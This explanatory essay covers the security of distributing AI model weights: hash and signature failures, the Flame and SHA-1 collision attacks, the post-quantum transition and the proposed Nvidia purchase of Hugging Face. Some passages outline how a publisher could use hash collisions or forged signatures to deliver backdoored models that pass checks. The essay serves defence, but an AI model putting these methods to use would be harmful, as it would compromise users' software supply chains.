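In TLS key agreement, each side sends a value such as gᵃ, computed from a secret number a. An attacker who could work out the secret a from gᵃ could derive the connection's encryption keys and read the traffic between the user and the real server, without needing a false certificate.

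An attacker who broke the key before the download ended could also change the file. The same keys that encrypt each record also protect it against changes, so he could replace a record with one of his own that passes the check. Over a single connection of one gigabit per second, 100 gigabytes of weights take about 13 minutes to download, so an attacker who broke the key in ten minutes could alter the last quarter of the file. If breaking it took a week, he could only read what he had recorded.

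Reading a public model is harmless, but the recording may also contain the access token that the user's program sends to the hub. If the token is still valid, the attacker can use it to upload files in the user's name.

Signatures and hashes of the file itself would still reveal an alteration, because neither depends on the secrecy of the connection.

### If an attacker could forge signatures

A break in a signature algorithm would do more damage to distribution. If forging signatures became practical, according to Hurst, an attacker could, for example, impersonate a server or sign a software update. To impersonate a hub, the attacker would forge a certificate that links the hub's address to his own key. He would still have to divert the user's connection, for instance from a Wi-Fi router, but the browser would then show a secure connection to the hub. Strong key agreement would not help,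 because the user would be agreeing on a key with the attacker.

He could also forge the real author's signature on a backdoored model without stealing a key or a login. PyPI's attestations and Sigstore's certificates also rely on signatures, so he could forge both. Requiring several signatures, as TUF does, protects against stolen keys, but if all the keys use the broken algorithm, forging three signatures is hardly more difficult than forging one.

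A transparency log would still offer some protection. The attacker could sign a false root but could not make it consistent with a root someone saved before the break, because the proof linking them consists only of hashes.

The table compares the effects of the possible failures, assuming each happens alone. The last two columns concern SHA-256, and distinguish an attacker who can only find collisions from one who can also find a second file that matches a given hash.

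| Guarantee | Key agreement breaks | Signatures break | SHA-256 collisions | SHA-256 second preimages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS delivers the server's file unaltered | Fails if the attack is fast enough | Fails | Fails if the attacker can get a prepared certificate signed | Fails |
| The author's signature identifies the file | Holds | Fails | Holds for files that the attacker did not help to write | Fails |
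| A hash recorded earlier identifies the file | Holds | Holds | Holds for files that the attacker did not help to write | Fails |
| A log root saved earlier proves an entry | Holds | Holds | Holds for entries that the attacker did not help to write | Fails |

### Why a recorded SHA-256 value would survive

Public-key algorithms depend on a relationship between a public value and a private one. For example, anyone may know gᵃ, but the system is secure only as long as nobody can calculate a from it. This relationship requires a lot of mathematical structure, and new discoveries about that structure can make the calculation easier.

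A plain hash has no private value. Learning to calculate a from gᵃ would not help an attacker find a malicious file that matches a recorded hash, because SHA-256 does not rely on that problem. It scrambles each block of the file through 64 rounds of simple operations. Cryptographers could still find a weakness in it, but that would be a separate discovery. Quantum computers would not help much either, because the best known general quantum search method would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to match a given SHA-256 value.

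Suppose a company records a model's hash in 2026 and downloads the model again in 2030, when an attacker can forge any signature the company's software accepts. The attacker poses as the hub and sends a backdoored version with a forged author's signature. The company's program computes the file's hash and rejects the file because the hash does not match the one recorded in 2026.

This works only if the attacker can't alter the record. If the company fetches a lock file from a code-hosting site in 2030 over a connection the attacker can intercept, the attacker could replace the lock file as well as the model. To install a new release, the company would need to get its hash from a trustworthy source, perhaps by phone if signatures and TLS no longer work. Users who want this protection should record the hashes of their important models now, which takes a few minutes for each.

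### MD5 and the Flame malware

Hash functions have failed before, and attackers have exploited one of the failures. MD5, a hash function from 1991, produces 128-bit values, so finding a collision should take about 2⁶⁴ evaluations. In 2004 a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang published the first collisions, and later improvements cut the time to seconds on an ordinary computer.

Flame was a piece of spying software that researchers discovered in 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It could spread by posing as Windows Update, for which its makers needed a certificate that Windows would accept as Microsoft's. They got it with an MD5 collision:

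1. Microsoft ran a service that automatically issued certificates to customers for managing software licences. It still used MD5, and Windows trusted the authority behind it.
2. The attackers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 value. One looked like an ordinary licensing certificate, while the other could sign software for current versions of Windows. They had to predict the serial number and dates that Microsoft's service would fill in.
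3. They requested the ordinary one, and the service signed its hash.
4. They copied the signature onto the other certificate. It was valid there too, because a signature covers only the hash.
5. A computer already infected with Flame told others on its local network that it was the update server, and sent them Flame as a signed update.

Nobody had stolen Microsoft's key or broken its signature algorithm. Microsoft stopped trusting the certificates in June 2012, eight years after the first MD5 collisions. Researchers had given a clear warning in 2008 by using MD5 collisions to forge a certificate authority's certificate, but the attackers needed only one forgotten service that still used MD5.

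### SHA-1 and the dishonest publisher

SHA-1 produces 160-bit values, so its designers aimed for about 2⁸⁰ evaluations per collision. In February 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 value. They needed about 2⁶³ evaluations, roughly 130,000 times fewer. The computation still took the equivalent of 6,500 years on a single processor core plus 110 years on a single graphics processor.

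The two PDFs had the same beginning, which limits what an attacker can do with such a pair. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin removed this limit for SHA-1, as Flame's makers had needed to do for MD5. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with any two files P₁ and P₂ and computes short blocks C₁ and C₂ such that

H(P₁ ‖ C₁) = H(P₂ ‖ C₂).

If the files are the same length at this point, he can add the same ending S to both and the hashes will still match, because the function processes a file in order and reaches the same state after either beginning. The computation took two months on 900 graphics processors.

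A dishonest publisher could use this on a model. P₁ would contain sound weights and P₂ backdoored ones, and the blocks would fit in a few hundred bytes of numbers that the model never uses. The publisher would release the first file, let experts examine it and wait for users to pin its SHA-1 value. He would then serve the second file to chosen targets, and it would pass every check against that value.

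He can't do the same to somebody else's model. The honest author's file does not end with a block C₁ that he calculated, so he would have to find another file that matches a hash he did not choose. This is the second-preimage problem, and it remains hard even for MD5. The best published attack on MD5's preimage resistance, from 2009, takes about 2¹²³ evaluations, compared with 2¹²⁸ for guessing. An old MD5 record of an honest file is therefore still good evidence that the file has not changed, although new records should not use MD5.

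Honest publishers can still be exposed to collisions, because others often write part of what they publish. Microsoft's service, for example, signed certificates that contained data from the attackers. A developer who accepts a prepared file from a contributor, or a curator who links to a prepared image, takes the same risk.

SHA-256 has held up much better. By 2024, cryptographers had produced actual collisions only for a version reduced to 31 of its 64 rounds.

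### Git's slow move away from SHA-1

Git computes its revision identifiers with SHA-1. Within months of the 2017 collision, its developers switched to a version of SHA-1 that checks for traces of the known attacks while computing the hash and rejects suspicious files. This stops attackers who use published methods, but perhaps not one with a new method.

The lasting solution is to replace SHA-1 with SHA-256. Git added experimental support for SHA-256 in 2020, and its developers dropped the experimental label in 2023. They have announced that version 3.0 will use it by default for new repositories. But a repository that uses SHA-256 cannot directly exchange data with one that uses SHA-1, and a hosting site has to support SHA-256 before its users can choose it. Existing links, lock files and scripts that mention a revision also contain its SHA-1 name.

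Revision identifiers on Hugging Face are 40 hexadecimal digits long, the length of a SHA-1 value. The reliance on SHA-1 matters less for large files, since their pointer files contain SHA-256 values. Settings and chat templates are usually small enough to be stored directly in Git, so the identifier protects them only with SHA-1. To exploit this, a dishonest publisher would have to hide the random-looking collision blocks in such a file, perhaps in a comment, and get them past Git's detector. Concerned users can record a SHA-256 value for every file in the repository.

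### Key agreement has moved first

Replacement has gone fastest in TLS key agreement. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025) reports that post-quantum encryption protected more than 35% of the non-automated web traffic reaching its network that year. Downloads by pip or a hub's client are automated, so the figure does not cover them. Many of these programs use the encryption library OpenSSL, which has offered post-quantum key agreement by default since version 3.5, released in April 2025. They can use it once someone updates the library, if the server supports it too.

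Most of these connections use a hybrid method. The two sides agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with an older algorithm, and derive the encryption keys from both. An attacker has to break both algorithms, so the hybrid also protects users if ML-KEM turns out to have a flaw. The hybrid requires little extra data. ML-KEM adds 2,272 bytes to the start of a connection, compared with 64 for the older algorithm.

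Engineers started with encryption, before signatures, because an attacker can record a connection today and decrypt it years later. A signature checked during a connection doesn't carry this risk, since nobody can impersonate a server in a connection that has already ended. This order was sensible for private messages and military secrets, but it is nearly backwards for public models, whose users need protection from forged files much more than secrecy.

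### Why signatures lag behind

The official deadlines follow the same sequence. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order of June 2026 requires the most important US systems to adopt post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, instead reports that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030, which conflicts with Matishak and Martin's account.

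Signatures are harder to replace than key agreement methods. Two computers can start using a new key agreement method as soon as both support it, and their connection is protected even if the rest of the internet has not changed. A new signature algorithm requires changes by the certificate authorities, the servers, everyone who signs code and every program that checks signatures. The upgrade gives little protection until the user's software stops trusting the last old authority. Hurst explains that an attacker who can forge certificates under an old authority can deceive any program that still trusts it, even one that already trusts the replacement.

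Some devices can never switch to new algorithms. The NSA warns that the algorithms for checking firmware, the software built into hardware, may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, so it advises buyers to require quantum-resistant algorithms from the start.

Size is another obstacle on the web. A typical TLS connection begins with about five signatures and two public keys. The server signs the exchange, two authorities sign certificates, and two public logs sign confirmations that they have recorded the server's certificate. The table shows how many bytes these signatures and keys add up to.

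| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Five signatures and two keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, a common older algorithm | 32 | 64 | 384 |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 1,312 | 2,420 | 14,724 |
| SLH-DSA, version with the smallest signatures | 32 | 7,856 | 39,344 |

A server can usually send about 14,600 bytes before it must wait for a reply, so even the smallest version of ML-DSA would delay many connections. In October 2025 Cloudflare announced an experiment with Google Chrome to avoid this delay. The certificate authority puts a large batch of certificates into a Merkle tree and signs only the root, which the browser can fetch in advance. The server then sends one signature, one key and a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. With ML-DSA and a batch of eight million certificates, these total about 4,500 bytes.

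None of this is a problem for signing a model. One SLH-DSA signature of 7,856 bytes is negligible beside 100 gigabytes of weights, and slow signing does not matter because the author signs the model only once.

### How to sign with nothing but a hash function

SLH-DSA is especially interesting for models because its security depends only on a hash function, which users of model signatures have to trust anyway. The idea goes back to a simple scheme by Leslie Lamport from the 1970s. To sign one file, the author:

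1. makes up 256 pairs of random numbers and keeps them secret;
2. publishes the hash of each number as the public key;
3. computes the file's SHA-256 value, which has 256 bits;
4. reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.

Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the public key. To sign a different file, a forger would have to work out some of the author's remaining secret numbers from their hashes. The author must not sign a second file with the same key, because that would reveal more numbers and let a forger combine numbers from both signatures. SLH-DSA uses Merkle trees to combine an enormous number of these small keys under one 32-byte public key.

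Other post-quantum signatures rely on newer mathematics that has been studied for less time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers that no production system used. A publisher worried about similar weaknesses can choose SLH-DSA, or sign with two algorithms and have users require both signatures. OpenSSH, which many developers use to log in to servers and code-hosting sites, takes the second approach. Valsorda recommends version 10.6, which offers keys that combine ML-DSA with an older algorithm.

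### Changing the algorithm behind old signatures

Signed models also face a threat that NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* calls "Trust Now, Forge Later". People may still download a model from 2026 in 2036 and check the original signature. If the algorithm has failed by then, an attacker can sign a backdoored file and date the signature 2026.

Sigstore mostly uses older algorithms that a quantum computer could break. Its developers have added ML-DSA to their list of possible algorithms, but still considered it experimental in 2025. The OpenSSF model-signing format builds on Sigstore's. No large hub or model publisher appears to have announced post-quantum signatures for its models.

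Operators of a log could protect the signatures it already contains without asking each author to sign again. While the old algorithm is still secure, they would sign the log's current root with SLH-DSA. The root depends on every entry, so this one signature of a few kilobytes would later prove that all of them existed before the break. A user's program could then accept a signature made with the old algorithm only if it is in that part of the log. The operators must have run the log honestly up to that point, and users need the new public key from a trustworthy source.

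TUF can change algorithms too, because its root file lists each key and its type. But a user's program accepts a new root file only if the old keys have signed it, so an attacker who can already forge the old signatures could send a false root file to anyone who has not yet updated. Those users would need a new copy of the program by some other route.

Publishing a second, post-quantum signature beside the old one is the easy part of the change. Authors could do so for a transitional period without breaking anyone's tools, but the new signature protects users only once their programs require it. If a program accepts either signature, an attacker can forge the weaker one and omit the other.

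## Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face: who should run the places everyone downloads from

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the hub has more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and over 18 million users. The purchase would give Nvidia control of both the servers from which much of the world gets open models and the programs that many people use to download and load them.

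Stanciuc (2026) calculates in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million, so Nvidia is evidently not buying the hub for its current revenue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had approached Huang because the company needed more computing power, support and visibility to keep growing, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*. Some of the money will go to Nvidia's competitors, because AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face's last funding round, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

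Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. On 28 October Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use the hub to hurt its rivals (Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not what officials had asked, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). A day later the department had neither challenged the deal nor issued a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review (方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). Euronews predicted significant concern from EU regulators (*Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*, 2026),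 but none seems to have taken a public position.

### What binds Nvidia to its promises

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer, and that users would choose their own frameworks, cloud services and chips. He also promised that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to build on the hub or deploy models through it. His announcement includes no penalty for breaking these promises and names no outside body to check them. Even a promise written into the merger agreement would normally bind only Nvidia and Hugging Face, and Nvidia will own Hugging Face after the sale.

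Nvidia made a similar promise when it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. The Chinese journalist 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that the Justice Department is examining that purchase too, but adds that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing.

Public assurances given during takeovers have a mixed history. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' accounts automatically. Two years later it began linking them. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million, less than 1% of the purchase price. It could do so only because Facebook had given the misleading information to a regulator, and it could not have fined Facebook for making the same claim in a blog post to users.

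Conditions imposed by a regulator are stronger than a company's own promises. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the network equipment maker Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions. The announcement came during a trade dispute over chips, so it is weak evidence about Nvidia's conduct, but it shows that a regulator can still act on a binding condition five years later. Unless an authority attaches conditions to the Hugging Face deal, Nvidia's main reason to keep its promises will be the risk that developers leave.

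### What an operator can do

How much this matters depends on what a hub's owner could do to its users, and hashes and signatures limit only some of those actions.

| Power | Example | Effect of hashes and signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Alter | Serve a changed file | They expose the change, if the hash or key came from elsewhere |
| Withhold | Refuse downloads to a country or a competitor | None directly, but they make a copy from elsewhere safe to accept |
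| Remove | Delete a model for everyone | The same, as long as someone kept a copy |
| Rank | List the owner's models first | None |
| Observe | Record who downloads what | None |

Operators have altered downloads before. In 2015 SourceForge, then a popular site for free software, took over the account that distributed the image editor GIMP for Windows and wrapped the installer in a program that offered users advertising software. GIMP's developers had left the site two years earlier and objected publicly. A hash published by the developers would have exposed the change. Nvidia would have far more to lose from altering a download than SourceForge did, and a developer who kept the original weights could prove the alteration with one command.

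Withholding files is harder to counter. In July 2019 GitHub cut off developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea from private repositories and paid services to comply with US sanctions, and it didn't get permission to restore full service in Iran until January 2021. A hash cannot make a server respond, but it lets someone accept the file from any other source, even an anonymous one. In August 2024 Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from its Hugging Face account, and programs that requested it by name stopped working. Other users soon uploaded copies. Anyone who had recorded the original hashes could check whether a copy was genuine, but everyone else had to trust the uploader.

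The hub decides which models appear first in a search, which ones it recommends, and which cloud service a "deploy" button leads to. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models to Hugging Face, with more than 500, so it would be ranking its own work against its competitors'. Checking the models' signatures would not reveal a bias, because ranking doesn't change the files. Outsiders would have to record search results over a long period and compare them with download figures that the hub itself supplies.

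The operator also sees which internet address requests which file. TLS hides this from everyone else on the network, but not from the operator's server. A chip company would benefit from knowing which of its large customers had started downloading models prepared for AMD's chips. The best protection is for the operator not to keep the records. In 2023 US prosecutors served three subpoenas on the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit that runs PyPI, asking among other things for the addresses that had downloaded certain users' packages. PyPI could not provide them because its download logs don't retain addresses. Huang's promises concern openness and do not mention download records.

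Hugging Face also writes the client that fetches the files and the `hf cache verify` command that checks them. A new owner could change either. A user can check files without relying on Nvidia by computing their SHA-256 hashes with any other program and comparing them with hashes recorded before the sale.

### A company

Companies run the largest hubs because they can afford the high cost of storing millions of models and distributing them for free, and can pay for investigators at short notice after a break-in. Google bought Kaggle in 2017 and still lets people share datasets and models there for free. Nvidia could afford to rehash every stored file each month, or to build the signature checks that no large hub yet requires.

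Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep the hub open. Open models give customers an alternative to the closed laboratories and keep more of the market tied to Nvidia's hardware, as Fortune (2026) explains. Nvidia benefits even from a competitor's model if people run it on Nvidia chips. It has a stronger conflict of interest over hardware, because Hugging Face's libraries also help people run models on AMD's and Google's chips. Nvidia could weaken that support by assigning fewer engineers to it and letting bugs accumulate, without breaking any promise in Huang's post.

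Nvidia had also invested nearly $50 billion in laboratories that develop advanced models by August, according to Fortune (2026). Some of these laboratories sell access to closed models that compete with the free ones on the hub.

GitHub is the closest precedent. Microsoft bought it for $7.5 billion in 2018 and promised that it would operate independently. In August 2025 GitHub's chief executive announced his departure, and Microsoft moved the company into its AI division without naming a successor, ending seven years of formal independence. Microsoft's competitors still keep their code on GitHub, so it has remained open despite the change. This is fairly encouraging for Hugging Face's users over the next few years, but it is little guide to the 2030s.

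### A nonprofit foundation

The Python Software Foundation's PyPI shows that an organisation with no chips to sell, no models to promote and no shareholders can run a distribution point on which nearly every AI company depends. Nobody can buy the foundation the way Nvidia is buying Hugging Face.

The foundation that runs PyPI has an annual budget of around $5 million. PyPI sent out 1.92 exabytes of data in 2025, according to its review of the year. At an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte, delivery alone would have cost about $19 million, nearly four times that budget. The foundation can manage this only because Fastly, a content delivery company, donates the service. PyPI's users therefore depend on a company too, though Fastly has less reason than Nvidia to care which packages they choose.

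In 2025 the foundation applied to the US National Science Foundation for $1.5 million over two years, which would have been its largest grant ever. It wanted to build tools that automatically examine every package at upload, because packages on PyPI are mostly examined only after someone reports them. The government would award the grant only if the foundation affirmed that it would not run any programmes that "advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. The condition covered everything the foundation did, not just the funded project, and the government could have demanded back money already spent. Repaying $1.5 million could have ruined the foundation, which had 14 employees. The board voted unanimously to withdraw the application, and the foundation announced this in October.

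In January 2026 Anthropic gave the foundation the same amount over two years, largely for security work. That solved the immediate problem, but it also moved a project to protect a public registry from a government's budget to that of one of the registry's large corporate users. The month before the grant decision became public, the foundation and several other operators of package registries had complained in a joint statement that a few organisations bear most of the costs while most commercial users contribute nothing.

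Model files would make the funding problem much worse. A million downloads of one 100-gigabyte model come to 100 petabytes, about 5% of all the data PyPI sent in 2025. To run a model hub, a foundation would need a large endowment, fees from heavy users, or donated bandwidth on a scale few companies could offer.

### Publishers on their own sites

If every developer distributed its own models, no single operator could withhold or rank them all, and an intruder on one server would reach one publisher's files instead of 3 million models. Users would also get each model directly from its maker, so anyone who knew the right address would avoid impostors.

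Meta distributed Llama 2 itself in July 2023. Users filled in a form with their name and employer, and Meta emailed them a link that expired after 24 hours. Meta's script then downloaded the weights and a list of MD5 values, and checked the weights against the list. The list came from the same server as the weights, so the check was useful only against accidental damage. Meta also learned who wanted the model and could turn people away. Many users preferred copies that others had put on Hugging Face.

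Meta could easily afford the servers, but a university group would pay about $100,000 for 100,000 downloads of a 100-gigabyte model at one cent per gigabyte. Small publishers also tend to neglect a site once the project ends. The Caffe models sat on servers like these, in some cases without https, and some of the millions of small websites that LAION links to lost their domains because nobody renewed them. Spreading files over many publishers limits the damage from each break-in but probably makes break-ins more frequent.

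### A government or public research body

Zenodo is a working example of a public repository. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, launched it in 2013 with EU support, and researchers use it to publish datasets, code and some models. Each new version gets its own permanent identifier and doesn't replace the old one. CERN has no commercial interest in which dataset people choose, and it plans decades ahead, much further than most technology companies do.

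Zenodo normally limits a record to 50 gigabytes, which is too little for the largest models. It still displays MD5 hashes beside its files, although MD5 has known collisions. A public body with modest funds may be slow to replace an outdated algorithm, though replacing MD5 would be cheap.

Some governments want their own hubs. India opened AIKosh, a national collection of datasets and models, in March 2025. A national hub protects a country's developers if a foreign company cuts them off, and the public can hold its operator to account through elections and courts. But an operator that belongs to the state is poorly placed to resist pressure from it. In January 2025 US health agencies took down public datasets to comply with a presidential order, and a judge ordered them to restore some of the data. Public funding can also stop suddenly. In April 2025 the contract that pays for CVE, the international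 catalogue of software vulnerabilities, came within a day of lapsing before the US government extended it.

### Mirrors and peer-to-peer networks

A user who already has a file's hash can download it from anybody. Peer-to-peer networks make this the normal way to request a file. In September 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its first model by posting a link for BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files to each other, on Twitter. The download works as follows:

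1. The publisher's program cuts the files into pieces, computes a hash of each piece and puts the hashes in a list. The link contains a hash of this list.
2. The user's program gets the list from any other participant and checks it against the link.
3. It requests the pieces from many participants at once and hashes each one on arrival. If a piece does not match the list, the program discards it and asks someone else.
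4. It offers the pieces it has checked to other users.

A 100-gigabyte model split into pieces of about 4 megabytes has roughly 24,000 of them, and the list of hashes takes up less than half a megabyte. A malicious participant can waste the user's time but cannot get a false piece accepted. This check happens by default, unlike in most tools for downloading from hubs. Each piece has its own hash, so the check also works when pieces arrive out of order.

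Mistral's link used the original version of BitTorrent, which relies on SHA-1. The second version uses SHA-256 and a Merkle tree.

The user still has to get the link from a trustworthy place. If someone had hijacked Mistral's Twitter account and posted a different link, BitTorrent would have delivered the wrong model with every piece intact. A link also refers to one fixed set of files, so users need another way to learn about new versions.

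Availability depends on how many people keep a copy. If each of n people is online with probability p, independently of the others, at least one is online with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 10%, fifty people make the file available 99.5% of the time, but three people only 27% of the time. Popular models would stay available, but obscure ones would disappear unless institutions agreed to keep them. Academic Torrents, a nonprofit project, has distributed research datasets over BitTorrent since 2013 and relies on universities and volunteers to keep copies.

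Peer-to-peer networks are less private than a hub. Any participant can see the addresses of others downloading the same file, so a company that wanted to keep its interest in a model secret would reveal it to strangers, not just to a single operator.

### Chinese users and copies run by others

Developers in mainland China already depend on copies, because Hugging Face's site became unreachable there without special software in 2023. Many of them use hf-mirror, an unofficial volunteer service that passes on the hub's contents. They set the `HF_ENDPOINT` variable so that Hugging Face's client sends its requests to the mirror.

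People who download through hf-mirror may not realise how much they are trusting its operator. The mirror supplies the files, the list of revisions and the checksums, so `hf cache verify` would not reveal a change made by the operator or by someone who broke in. Pinning a revision would not help either, because the client requests that revision from the mirror and does not recompute the identifier. The client may also send the mirror the user's access token, which the operator could use on the real hub. There is no public evidence that hf-mirror's operator has done any of this, and the mirror has saved many people a lot of trouble.

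The user can do without that trust by getting the hashes elsewhere. Many developers also upload their models to ModelScope, a separate hub that the Chinese company Alibaba launched in 2022. If a developer publishes the same weights on both hubs, the user can download them from hf-mirror and compare their SHA-256 values with those on ModelScope. An attacker would then have to change both copies. The comparison is less useful if a third party uploaded the model to ModelScope, because they might have copied it from an altered source.

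ModelScope has the same conflict of interest that Hugging Face would have under Nvidia. Alibaba, which runs ModelScope, also develops the Qwen models and sells cloud computing, so it ranks its own models against its competitors' and can see who downloads them. Chinese authorities can order it to remove a model, just as American authorities could order Hugging Face to.

An American order to remove Chinese models would affect companies in the United States too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service.

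According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, Nvidia notes in its filing on the deal that some groups are lobbying for stricter controls on open-source software. Nvidia also warns there that many important open models come from China and that restrictions on them could hurt Hugging Face's business. If the government banned these models, a hub would be the obvious place to enforce the ban, because one American company would be easier to instruct than thousands of users.

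If Hugging Face had to remove Qwen, American users would be in much the same position as Chinese users are now. They could get the weights from ModelScope or over BitTorrent, and use a hash recorded before the removal to check that the files were the same.

### Where the answers differ

The disagreement over whether a company or a foundation should run these sites is mostly about money. A company backed by a large business can pay for storage and security, but that business has interests of its own. A foundation avoids this conflict by having many donors, but spends much of its time raising money. Before the sale, Hugging Face was between the two, a company with several rival chip makers among its investors, none of which owned it. The purchase ends that arrangement, which probably did more to keep Hugging Face neutral than any promise.

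A network that can remove malware quickly is also easier for a government to censor, because an operator that can delete a malicious model within hours can also delete a lawful one that the government dislikes. PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. Nobody can remove a file from BitTorrent this way, since it stays available for as long as anyone shares it. Separate hubs are a middle case, since each operator can delete only the copies it hosts. When Hugging Face disabled timdedid's malicious models, an identical copy was still available in Ollama's library. Someone could publish a list of hashes for programs to refuse, but an attacker can get around it by changing one byte of the file.

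Malware is the more frequent danger for most users, so for everyday downloads a network whose operator can remove files seems preferable to one with no operator. A developer in a country that might face sanctions could reasonably prefer the network with no operator.

People who depend on one operator also lose time when its hub is down. Suppose a hub is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If a second hub is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year. A mirror that fetches files from the first hub on request isn't independent, because it fails when the hub does.

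One organisation can store the files while another publishes their hashes, although most of these arguments rest on the assumption that the same one must do both. Publishing the hashes is also far cheaper. If each of the hub's 3.3 million repositories had 20 files, and each entry took 100 bytes, a complete list of names and hashes would come to 6.6 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A foundation or a group of universities could keep such a list as a public log on a small budget, while Nvidia, Alibaba and volunteers stored the petabytes of files. The programming language Go already uses separate systems for the two jobs, although Google runs both the checksum database and the main package server.

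A log like this would make it hard for any operator to alter a published file unnoticed, and would let users accept copies from anywhere if an operator withheld or removed a file. Regulators could require Hugging Face, as a condition of the Nvidia deal, to submit its hashes to an outside log and let others mirror public models. This condition would be easier to verify than a general promise of openness. Ranking and observation would need separate rules, such as a limit on how long the hub may keep download records and a ban on sharing them with Nvidia's sales staff.
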